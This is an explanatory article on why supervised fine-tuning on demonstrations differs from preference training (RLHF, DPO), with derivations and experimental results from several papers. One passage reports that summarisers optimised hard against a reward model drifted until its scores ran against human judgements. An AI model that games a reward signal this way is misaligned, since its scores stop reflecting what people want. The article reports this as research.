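# Why imitation-based supervised fine-tuning cannot instil preferences, and what the alignment tax is

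## What are demonstrations, comparisons and alignment training?

Developers use alignment training to make a language model behave as they and its users want, which includes following instructions, staying truthful and declining to help with harm. The training uses two main kinds of data. A demonstration is an example answer to a prompt, which the model learns to reproduce. A comparison is a pair of answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses demonstrations, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and related methods use comparisons. Most assistants are trained with both. Researchers disagree about why good demonstrations should not be enough on their own, and about how much alignment training as a whole reduces a model's other abilities.

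### From predicting text to copying answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training on a vast body of text, much of it web pages, adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. A model trained this way is called a base model. To generate text, a program draws a next token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

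A base model continues whatever text it is given, even when that text is a question. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue by asking the same question about Germany and then Italy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute such failures to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks.

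SFT keeps the objective and changes the text. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write answers, and trained on roughly 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the demonstration and $\pi$ for the model, so that $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The quantity that training tries to lower, the loss, is

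$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = -\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Each term depends on the probability the model assigns to one demonstrated token, given the prompt and the demonstrated tokens before it. A token with probability 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Lowering the sum therefore raises the probability of the whole demonstration. The prompt's tokens usually do not count towards the loss, as Lambert explains, so training teaches the model to write answers rather than users' questions.

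### Comparisons and reward models

After SFT, OpenAI's contractors switched from writing answers to ranking them. For each prompt, they ordered between four and nine answers from best to worst, most of them generated by the fine-tuned models. A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The labels are noisy, since the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The labels also reflect the tastes of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues say that their models match the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, and not "human values" at large.

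To make use of such labels for answers that nobody has judged, developers train a reward model. This is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The link between scores and labels comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It assumes that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

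$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Call the better answer in a comparison "chosen", $y_c$, and the other "rejected", $y_r$. The loss for that comparison is the negative log of the probability that the reward model gives to the label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

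### KL divergence

The next step is to train the language model to write answers with high scores. Left unchecked, this goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it has seen. Developers therefore hold the language model close to an earlier version of itself, the reference model, which in the classic recipe is the model after SFT. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over answers, it is

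$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The divergence measures how much more probable answers drawn from $p$ are under $p$ than under $q$, averaged on a log scale. It is zero when the two distributions agree. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of $p$ and $q$, and swapping them sometimes changes the result drastically.

Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, and each makes up half of the data. A narrow model always writes A. A loose model writes A, B and a useless answer C, each a third of the time. The divergence from the data to the model is infinite for the narrow model, because it never gives the answer that makes up half of the data, and 0.41 for the loose model. The divergence from the model to the data is 0.69 for the narrow model and infinite for the loose model, because C never occurs in the data.

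Researchers call the direction from target to model "forward" KL and the direction from model to target "reverse" KL. Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for missing anything the target contains, so it pushes the model to cover everything, at the risk of producing some bad answers that lie between the good ones. Reverse KL heavily penalizes producing what the target rules out, but penalizes omissions only lightly. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, points out that an answer the model never gives adds exactly zero to the reverse divergence. Dropping an answer still carries a penalty, because its probability has to go to other answers (hence the narrow model's 0.69), but that penalty is finite.

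SFT minimizes the forward KL divergence from the data to the model, because its loss, averaged over the data, equals that divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model. RLHF corresponds to reverse KL. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) classifies the two methods the same way.

### From scores to behaviour

RLHF, in its standard form, looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

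$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over the prompts in the training set. The first term is the mean score of the model's answers. The second is the penalty for straying from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the number $\beta$ sets how heavily it weighs. In practice the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Then the model writes new answers and the cycle repeats. Answers that come from the model in training are on-policy data. Demonstrations by people, or by some other model, are off-policy.

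This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta} \; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

The new probability of each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, then divided by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives a curt answer 80% of the time and a helpful one 20% of the time, with scores of 0 and 1. The helpful answer's probability rises to 40% at $\beta = 1$, 65% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.98% at $\beta = 0.1$. Because the new probabilities are scaled from the reference model's, an answer that the reference model almost never gives needs a very high score to become common.

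RLHF counts as reverse KL because substituting the solution back into the objective gives $-\beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ plus a constant, so maximising the objective minimises the divergence from the model $\pi$ to the target $\pi^*$. Reverse KL is an average over the model's own answers, so training needs samples from the model, whereas forward KL needs samples from the target. *UOPD* (2026), a method for training AI agents, uses both directions, with reverse KL on actions the model took and SFT on a stronger model's corrections.

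Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reads the solution backwards: if $\pi^*$ is the best model for some reward, then the score of an answer must equal $\beta \log \big(\pi^*(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels in any comparison. Putting this expression in place of the score in the reward model's loss gives

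$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

which trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

### The order of the stages

Post-training is the name for everything that happens after the base model is finished. The leading companies publish little about theirs. The Allen Institute for AI publishes everything, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document each stage of a model family together with its data. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers, went through four stages in this order:

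| Stage | Data | Who wrote the answers or text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 6 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text | mostly people |
| SFT | about 2.3 million demonstrations | two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
| DPO | 200,000 comparisons | Qwen3 32B (chosen) and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | Olmo 3 itself |

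Several details differ from the textbook method. The last portion of the base model's training text already contained instructions and worked reasoning, so the base model and the assistant are less distinct than the names suggest. The team assumed that the larger model writes the better answer, instead of having each comparison judged individually. Reinforcement learning came last and was the only stage to use on-policy data. It relied mainly on automatic checks instead of a reward model trained on comparisons. A program compares a mathematical result with the known answer or runs code against tests, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A language model grades open-ended chat. The team also left out the KL penalty, so no term in the objective pulls the model back towards a reference model, though the algorithm still limits the size of each update.

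Other recipes reorder, skip or add stages. Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through reinforcement learning before DPO, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares versions of Olmo 3 that were trained differently. The Instruct version answers without lengthy reasoning, and its SFT starts from the Think version's SFT model. The RL-Zero versions are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. Some developers now train several specialist models by SFT and reinforcement learning, then train one final model, on its own answers, to match them all. Lambert finds this pattern in DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, among others.

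### Two senses of "preference"

Descriptions of all these methods use the word "preference", which has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean a ranking of answers by quality, or it can mean a disposition, which is a model's lasting tendency to give some kinds of answer and not others. A reward model has a ranking but no disposition to write anything, since it only outputs scores. A model that has just been through SFT has many dispositions, such as writing in complete sentences and a polite tone, although it has never been shown a worse answer beside a better one. RLHF uses a ranking to train a disposition into the model.

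Rafailov and colleagues give an example in which a model could rank answers correctly but still be disposed to give bad ones. Suppose half of all people believe a common misconception. A good assistant should be aware of the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers about the subject. A model that faithfully mirrored the population would assert it that often, and might do so even if it could pick out the true statement when shown both.

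Much of the disagreement about SFT depends on what a writer means by "preference". Rafailov and colleagues describe fine-tuning on good demonstrations as the most straightforward approach to preference learning, which makes sense if a preference is a disposition. Lambert draws a sharper contrast, in which SFT gives the model a specific response to learn, whereas RLHF gives it something closer to a ranking by showing what a better response looks like and which responses to avoid.

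Two claims about this training need testing against the evidence. One is that imitation cannot instil preferences, so no number of demonstrations, however good, can replace comparisons. The other is that alignment training reduces a model's abilities, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax".

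## What does imitating demonstrations teach, and what does it leave out?

The claim that imitation cannot instil preferences rests on a property of the SFT loss. A model that minimises this loss perfectly gives each answer exactly as often as the demonstrators did, but how often people give an answer may not reflect how good it is.

### Copying frequencies

Suppose many demonstrators answer the same prompt $x$, and write $q(y \mid x)$ for the share of them who give answer $y$. Averaged over their demonstrations, the SFT loss is the forward KL divergence plus a constant:

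$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x) \;=\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \pi\big) + H(q), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log q(y \mid x).$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_y q \log q$ on the left gives the right-hand side. $H(q)$ is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, which measures how varied they are and does not depend on the model. Training can therefore lower the loss only until the model matches the demonstrators, with $\pi(y \mid x) = q(y \mid x)$ for every answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result and relates SFT to behavioural cloning, an older method that trains an agent to predict what an expert would do.

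A training set usually holds only one or a few demonstrations per prompt, so the model has to learn frequencies across similar prompts. If a fifth of the contractors answer medical questions with a bare refusal, training pulls the model towards refusing about a fifth of medical questions, including new ones. The derivation describes a perfect learner, and how close a real model comes to that depends on the amount of data, the size of the model and when the developer stops training.

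### Three answers and two groups of graders

Say that demonstrators give answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. SFT then pulls the model towards 50/30/20.

Two groups of graders now compare the answers, and one likes A best while the other likes C best. For each group, the favourite gets a score of 2 and the other two answers get 0, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that graders pick the favourite over either other answer 88% of the time. With the SFT model as the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the favourite's probability by $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and then rescales all three probabilities to sum to one. If C is the favourite, its 0.2 becomes 1.48 and the total becomes 2.28, so C ends up with 65% after rescaling.

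| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| SFT, whichever answer graders like best | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Preference training, graders like A best | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Preference training, graders like C best | 22% | 13% | 65% |

Both preference-trained models have a worse SFT loss than the copy. The copy's loss is 1.03, which is the entropy of the demonstrations and so the lowest possible. The model that favours A has a loss of 1.46, and the one that favours C has a loss of 1.45. Running SFT on the same demonstrations again after preference training would pull the model back towards 50/30/20 and undo the improvement.

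Getting rid of a bad answer is harder still. Suppose graders think C is harmful. Cutting its probability to 1%, and scaling up A and B to make up the difference, adds 0.43 to the SFT loss. Cutting it to 0.1% adds 0.88, and cutting it to zero makes the loss infinite.

### The argument by premises

The case against imitation can now go into three lines:

1. The SFT loss depends on the demonstrations only through which answers they contain and how often.
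2. The same answers, with the same frequencies, can go with opposite rankings by quality.
3. So the loss is the same whichever ranking is true, and minimising it cannot favour the better answer in both cases.

This argument is valid, but it applies only to the loss and the data that go into it, so it supports a narrower conclusion than "supervised fine-tuning cannot instil preferences". A base model may already contain information about quality. A developer can also select demonstrations by quality, and then how often each kind of response appears in the data reflects some of the ranking.

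Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, worked out how much such selection changes a model. If a grader picks the better of two answers drawn from the model, and SFT trains the model on the winners alone, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times its average chance of beating another answer from the old model. In the example where graders like C best, C rises from 20% to 32%, still behind A at 42%.

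The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons that the new model's answers win against the old model's. Zhang and Ranganath proved that SFT on winners raises the win rate above 50% by exactly twice the variance of the chance of winning across the old model's answers. The gain is therefore larger when the old model's answers vary more in quality, and zero when they are all equally good. In the example, the win rate rises to 55%. The preference-trained model in the last row of the table would reach 67%, and a model that always gave C would reach 80%. With more than two possible answers, a round of SFT on winners never reaches the maximum win rate, and a lower loss during training does not guarantee a higher win rate. These results assume that training reaches its target exactly. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, SFT performed about as the theory predicted, while RLHF fell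 well short of what the theory predicted for it.

### What this means for real text

A, B and C are single blocks, but real answers run to hundreds of tokens. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. Their introduction lists reasons why imitating human text differs from writing well.

Supervised fine-tuning penalises serious and trivial errors alike. The derivation in *Learning What to Imitate* (2026), a paper on training with a stronger model's answers, shows why. The loss is an equally weighted average over tokens, and at each position the target puts all the probability on the token in the demonstration. Suppose the demonstration is "The flight leaves on Tuesday". If the model gives "leaves" a probability of 0.1 because most of its probability is on "departs", that token adds 2.3 to the sum,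 though a reader would not notice the difference. Giving "Tuesday" a probability of 0.1 because most of the probability is on "Thursday" also adds 2.3, though that error would make the reader miss the flight.

Another reason is that the loss trains the model to imitate all the demonstrations, including the poor ones. Stiennon and colleagues used summaries that Reddit users had attached to their own posts as demonstrations. Even after filtering, graders with high standards gave only 23% of these summaries top marks, so a model that imitated them perfectly would produce summaries of equally uneven quality.

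They also point to a mismatch between training and use. During SFT, the model predicts each token after text that a person wrote, but when it generates an answer, it has to continue its own text. An early slip can lead to a passage unlike anything in the demonstrations, where training has given the model little guidance. This problem has less to do with preferences than the other two, and it may be less serious than it looks. Zeng and colleagues cite recent theory and experiments in which cloning an expert does not get worse as the task gets longer. However, the theory assumes that training minimises the loss exactly, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

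Developers can try to fix some of this when the model generates text. Beam search, for example, keeps several promising partial answers at each step and returns the most probable complete one it finds. Stiennon and colleagues say it often improves quality but can lead to repetition and other flaws. They instead trained their model using comparisons between summaries, and graders preferred its summaries to those the Reddit users wrote.

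### Do good answers push out bad ones?

One objection is that SFT on good answers also suppresses bad ones, without anyone labelling them. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of a good answer must lower that of others. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue along these lines in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, proving that if the SFT loss falls to zero, the probability of the demonstrated answer reaches one and that of the rejected answer reaches zero.

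The proof covers the special case where the loss falls to zero, which can happen only if each prompt has a single demonstrated answer and the model has memorised it. If a prompt has three demonstrated answers that appear 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the loss can't go below 1.03. Memorising the answer to one prompt also doesn't determine how the model responds to another.

The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, but training can still make a good answer and a bad one more probable at the same time. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability below one in $10^{30}$. Training could make two such answers a million times more probable, and they would still take up a negligible share of the total. The increase can come from other texts, which hold almost all the probability.

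In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model with 350 million parameters, on HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons between replies in conversations with an assistant. They trained it only on the chosen replies, but the probability of the rejected replies rose too, sometimes above that of the chosen ones.

Hong and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which has a term for each token in the demonstration but none that directly penalises a rejected reply. Both replies continue the same conversation in the same kind of language, and the model computes their probabilities with the same parameters, so an update that makes one more probable tends to make the other more probable too. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) traces more generally how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others.

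The *ORPO* experiment was a pilot with one small model and one data set, so it can't show how often bad answers become more likely along with good ones. But it does refute the objection that making good answers more likely must make bad ones less likely, because one clear counterexample is enough. SFT may well separate chosen and rejected answers better when they have less in common.

### Does frequency reveal quality?

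A more serious objection is to the second premise. If demonstrators try to write well, they should give good answers more often than bad ones, so the frequencies would contain a ranking after all.

Psychologists and economists have long modelled choices this way, and Zeng and colleagues carry one such model over to demonstrations. Suppose that each demonstrator has habits, so that without any regard to quality they would give answer $y$ with probability $q_0(y)$, and that quality $r(y)$ then shifts the choice:

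$$q(y) \;\propto\; q_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

This has the same form as the solution of the RLHF objective, with people in place of the language model and habits in place of the reference model. Solving for quality gives $r(y) = \beta \log\big(q(y)/q_0(y)\big)$ plus a constant, so an answer is good if people give it more often than they would from habit alone.

So we can infer a ranking from demonstrations only if we know people's habits. If habit alone would lead people to each of the three answers equally often, then a 50/30/20 split means that A is best and C worst. But if habit alone would produce a 60/35/5 split, the same demonstrations imply the reverse ranking. C is now best because people choose it four times as often as they would by habit, while they choose A and B slightly less often.

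The model also assumes that demonstrators choose from all possible answers, an assumption Zeng and colleagues name as a limitation. People cannot choose an answer that has not occurred to them. A short, elegant proof may be rarer than a long, clumsy one only because fewer people find it, and a careful answer may be rare because it takes an hour to write. Where the assumptions hold, a developer can try to recover a reward from demonstrations, but that requires a different method from plain SFT.

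Plain SFT would copy the frequencies even if they did reveal quality. If A is best because people choose it most often, the trained model still gives B or C half of the time. A developer can instead have the model always take the most probable next token rather than draw one at random. Stiennon and colleagues did this in their final evaluations because it worked better than the other sampling methods they tried. In the example, taking the most probable answer means always giving A, which suits graders who like A best but not those who prefer C.

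### When every demonstration is correct

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) found that maximising likelihood, which is the same as minimising the SFT loss, can fail even when every demonstration is correct.

In this setting, each question may have a vast number of correct answers, just as a mathematical problem can have many valid written solutions. A demonstrator shows one correct answer to each training question. The learner, meaning the algorithm that turns demonstrations into a model, never sees a wrong answer and gets no feedback on its own answers. It succeeds if its accuracy on new questions is at most $\varepsilon$ below the demonstrator's, even if its style differs.

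No learner can do this without some assumption. A common one is that the demonstrator's behaviour, including how often each answer appears, belongs to a known and fairly small set of possibilities. Maximising likelihood then works well, with an error inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the learner has a finite list $\mathcal{R}$ of marking schemes, each specifying which answers are correct, and that the true scheme is on the list. They prove that this assumption is weaker when the demonstrators are always correct. They argue that it is easier to describe what makes a solution correct than to predict how a particular student will write one.

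One of their failure cases needs only a single question and two marking schemes. Scheme 1 accepts 100 answers and scheme 2 accepts 101, with only one answer, $y^*$, in common. Scheme 2 is the true one, and the demonstrator always writes $y^*$. Suppose the learner chooses between two models, each of which spreads its probability evenly over the answers that one scheme accepts. Each demonstration has a probability of 1/100 under the first model and 1/101 under the second. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses the first model, and more demonstrations only strengthen the mistake. The chosen model gives a wrong answer 99% of the time, although every demonstration it trained on was correct.

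A language model doesn't have to spread its probability evenly, and with enough training it would learn to write $y^*$. That flexibility allows a different failure, which Joshi and colleagues also prove. If the learner may use any model that at least one scheme on the list would always mark correct, maximising likelihood determines its answers to the training questions but not to new ones. Suppose that 0 is the only correct answer to every question, and that the list also contains a scheme that accepts both 0 and 1. A model that answers 0 to every training question and 1 to everything else then has the highest possible likelihood. Real networks usually generalise more sensibly than this, but that comes from their design and earlier training, since maximising likelihood alone doesn't require it.

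From the same data, another learner succeeds. It gives each marking scheme a weight, starting at 1, and answers each question with whatever answer has the most total weight behind it. After each demonstration it does two things:

- It discards every scheme that would have rejected the demonstration.
- It doubles the weight of each remaining scheme that would have rejected the learner's own answer.

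The doubling works even though the learner does not know whether its answer was wrong, because the total weight never grows. The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstration did, so the weight discarded is at least as large as the weight added. The true scheme is never discarded, and its weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the starting total $|\mathcal{R}|$, so the learner makes at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes. With a million schemes, the limit is 19. With the two schemes, the learner makes no mistakes, since both accept $y^*$ and no other answer has as much weight behind it.

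From this, Joshi and colleagues derive how many demonstrations are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator, except with a small probability $\delta$. Up to constant factors, the number is

$$\frac{\log |\mathcal{R}| + \log (1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ if every demonstration is correct,} \qquad \frac{\log |\mathcal{R}| + \log (1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ in general.}$$

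Neither the number of possible answers nor the number of correct ones matters. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. For example, if the list contains every reward model that one neural network could become with different parameters, $\log |\mathcal{R}|$ is at most proportional to the number of parameters.

Learning from imperfect demonstrators takes many more demonstrations. At a margin of one percentage point, $1/\varepsilon$ is 100 and $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, proved that in general no learner that returns a single answer can avoid needing the larger number. In their example, a question has two possible answers, and demonstrators choose the right one 52% of the time. A learner that guesses is right half of the time, two points less often than the demonstrators. To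 come within one point, it has to identify the right answer by its slightly higher frequency, and telling 52% from 48% takes thousands of demonstrations. A learner that may return two answers, and is scored on the better one, avoids this problem by returning both. But somebody then has to pick the better answer, which is the kind of judgement that a comparison records.

These results point to the likelihood objective as the cause of the failure, since the demonstrations held enough information for another learner to succeed. They do not yet provide a replacement for SFT. As written, the new method must store a weight for every scheme on the list, so for a neural network its memory use grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for language models as an open problem.

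The method aims to match the demonstrators under every marking scheme on a list supplied in advance, and it does not extract a ranking from the demonstrations either. For the same three answers, the list could contain one scheme that accepts only A, one that accepts only B and one that accepts only C. The demonstrators are right 50% of the time under the first scheme, 30% under the second and 20% under the third. To match them under all three, a model has to give A at least 50% of the time, B at least 30% and C at least 20%. These minimums add up to 100%, so only the copy meets them all.

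## What happens when the same answers are used as examples and as comparisons?

If comparisons contain information that demonstrations lack, a model trained on comparisons should be better than one trained only by SFT. OpenAI's early experiments found that it was, but the models trained on comparisons also had more data. Later experiments used the same answers for both methods.

### OpenAI's early results

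Stiennon and colleagues asked people to choose between a model's summary of a Reddit post and the one the post's author wrote. People chose the model's summary 61% of the time when the model was trained with RLHF. They chose it only 43% of the time when the model was trained only by SFT, even though that model was ten times as large.

Some of the advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, which can hold more of the post. Length explains about a third of the gap between the two methods for models with 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries from the RLHF model of that size to the Reddit posters' own about 65% of the time. The RLHF models were also better at summarising news articles, although their fine-tuning data contained none.

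For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers. From least to most preferred, the contractors ranked the base model GPT-3, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, the SFT model, and the RLHF model. They preferred the largest RLHF model to the SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, ranked the models similarly.

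Neither experiment shows that comparisons teach more than demonstrations, because each RLHF model drew on the same data as its SFT counterpart and on additional data. InstructGPT's RLHF model started from the SFT model and also used rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. In the summarisation experiment, Reddit users wrote the demonstrations, while contractors whom the researchers had trained and monitored made nearly 65,000 comparisons. If those contractors had spent the same hours writing good summaries, SFT might have closed part of the gap. Stiennon and colleagues say they did not collect such demonstrations because of the cost.

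The amount of data does not fully explain the results either. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned two more copies of GPT-3 on about a million examples each, from public collections of language tasks, and both did slightly worse than the SFT model trained on 13,000 prompts. Comparisons also influenced that SFT model, because the team used the reward model's scores to pick the final version. They trained it for 16 passes through the demonstrations. Its loss on unseen demonstrations got worse after the first pass, but people liked its answers better with more training.

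### Weak answers, used both ways

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed most of this confound in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They hypothesise that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the delta, even when both are worse than what the model would write itself.

They started from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by many different models, with scores from GPT-4. They discarded every answer from a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. The best model left was Vicuna-33B, an older system. For each prompt, they labelled the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. They then trained one copy of each Llama model with SFT on the chosen answers and another with DPO on the pairs.

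Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before this training, 56.1 after SFT and 64.5 after DPO. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and to 59.0 with DPO. The largest drop after SFT was in instruction following. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as word limits, the larger model fell from 78.2 to 59.9 after SFT but rose to 81.1 after DPO. Both methods slightly lowered the larger model's coding score, and DPO lowered it a little more.

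The fall after SFT is expected, because the model could lower the loss only by copying answers worse than its own. The gain after DPO is harder to explain. DPO also used the rejected answers, but these were even worse than the chosen ones, so they could help only as a contrast. DPO used smaller learning rates too, so it changed the model in smaller steps. That could explain why it did less damage than SFT, but not why it improved the model.

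### Counting bold headings

To see the effect more clearly, Geng and colleagues counted the sections with bold headings in each answer instead of judging its quality. When they asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to include bold sections, it wrote 5.9 on average. They then had the same model write training answers with exactly two, three or nine sections, and trained separate copies of it on them.

| Method | Sections in the demonstrated or chosen answer | Sections in the rejected answer | Sections written after training |
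|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on three-section answers reduced the number of sections the model wrote towards three. When DPO used the same kind of answer as the preferred answer in each pair, the model ended up writing 81 sections, even though no answer in its training data had more than three. In practice, it was putting almost every word in bold.

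The last two rows are controls. If DPO always raised the count, or if three-section answers did, the count would also have risen with equal pairs, but it hardly moved. With the order reversed, the count fell almost to one. So the result depended on which answer was labelled "chosen".

A demonstration therefore gives the model a target to match, while a comparison only shows it which direction to move in. When the answers had two or three sections, SFT moved the model's section count towards theirs, and DPO moved it past them. The rule is rough for SFT, since the model trained on nine-section answers wrote 24.6 sections, which simple copying does not explain.

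The comparisons push the model towards more sections without setting a point at which to stop. In the DPO loss, the margin is the difference that measures how far training has favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one. Because three sections beat two in every pair here, widening the margin always lowers the loss, which falls from 0.13 at a margin of 2 to 0.0025 at 6 but never reaches zero. If judges had preferred three sections only 88% of the time, the average loss would be lowest at a margin of 2, and widening the margin further would raise it. Even then, the comparisons would not show whether ten sections are better than three, or eighty better than ten.

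Stiennon and colleagues had found a similar problem with a reward model. They trained a series of summarisers to score highly on it, with weaker and weaker KL penalties that let each one move further from the SFT model. People's ratings of the summaries first rose and then fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's judgements.

### A model's own answers

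Bold headings are a matter of style, but Geng and colleagues also tested general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen answers itself, so they could not be better than its own. It answered 50,000 prompts, always taking the most probable next token, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same prompts.

SFT of the larger model on its own answers lowered its average from 63.9 to 62.7, possibly because it overfitted to them. DPO with the larger model's answers as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected raised the average to 64.3, with gains on seven of the eight benchmarks. DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. Nobody had checked which answer in each pair was better, and the smaller model must sometimes have written the better one, so the chosen answers only had to be better on average.

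A gain of 0.4 points would be weak evidence by itself, but it is more convincing because the reversed pairs moved the average in the opposite direction, as they had in the bold-headings test.

### Matching a recipe with stronger teachers

The gains were larger when Geng and colleagues applied the idea to the full post-training recipe of Tülu 3, an open family of assistants from the Allen Institute for AI. To build its comparisons, Tülu 3's developers collected answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o judge them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took all the chosen answers from one small model and all the rejected answers from an even smaller one. Instead of using a judge, they assumed that the larger model's answer was better.

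| Comparisons used for DPO | Benchmark average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 comparisons | various larger models | 63.0 |

The best small pair matched the original data across 11 benchmarks, but the averages make the result look clearer than it is. Qwen 2.5 3B is about as good as Tülu-3-8B-SFT overall but much better at mathematics. It scores 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, where Tülu started at 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 does not show that it surpassed the model it learned from. GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, gives better evidence. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 66.2 there, below Tülu's initial 76.0, yet DPO with Qwen's answers as the chosen ones raised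 Tülu to 79.8.

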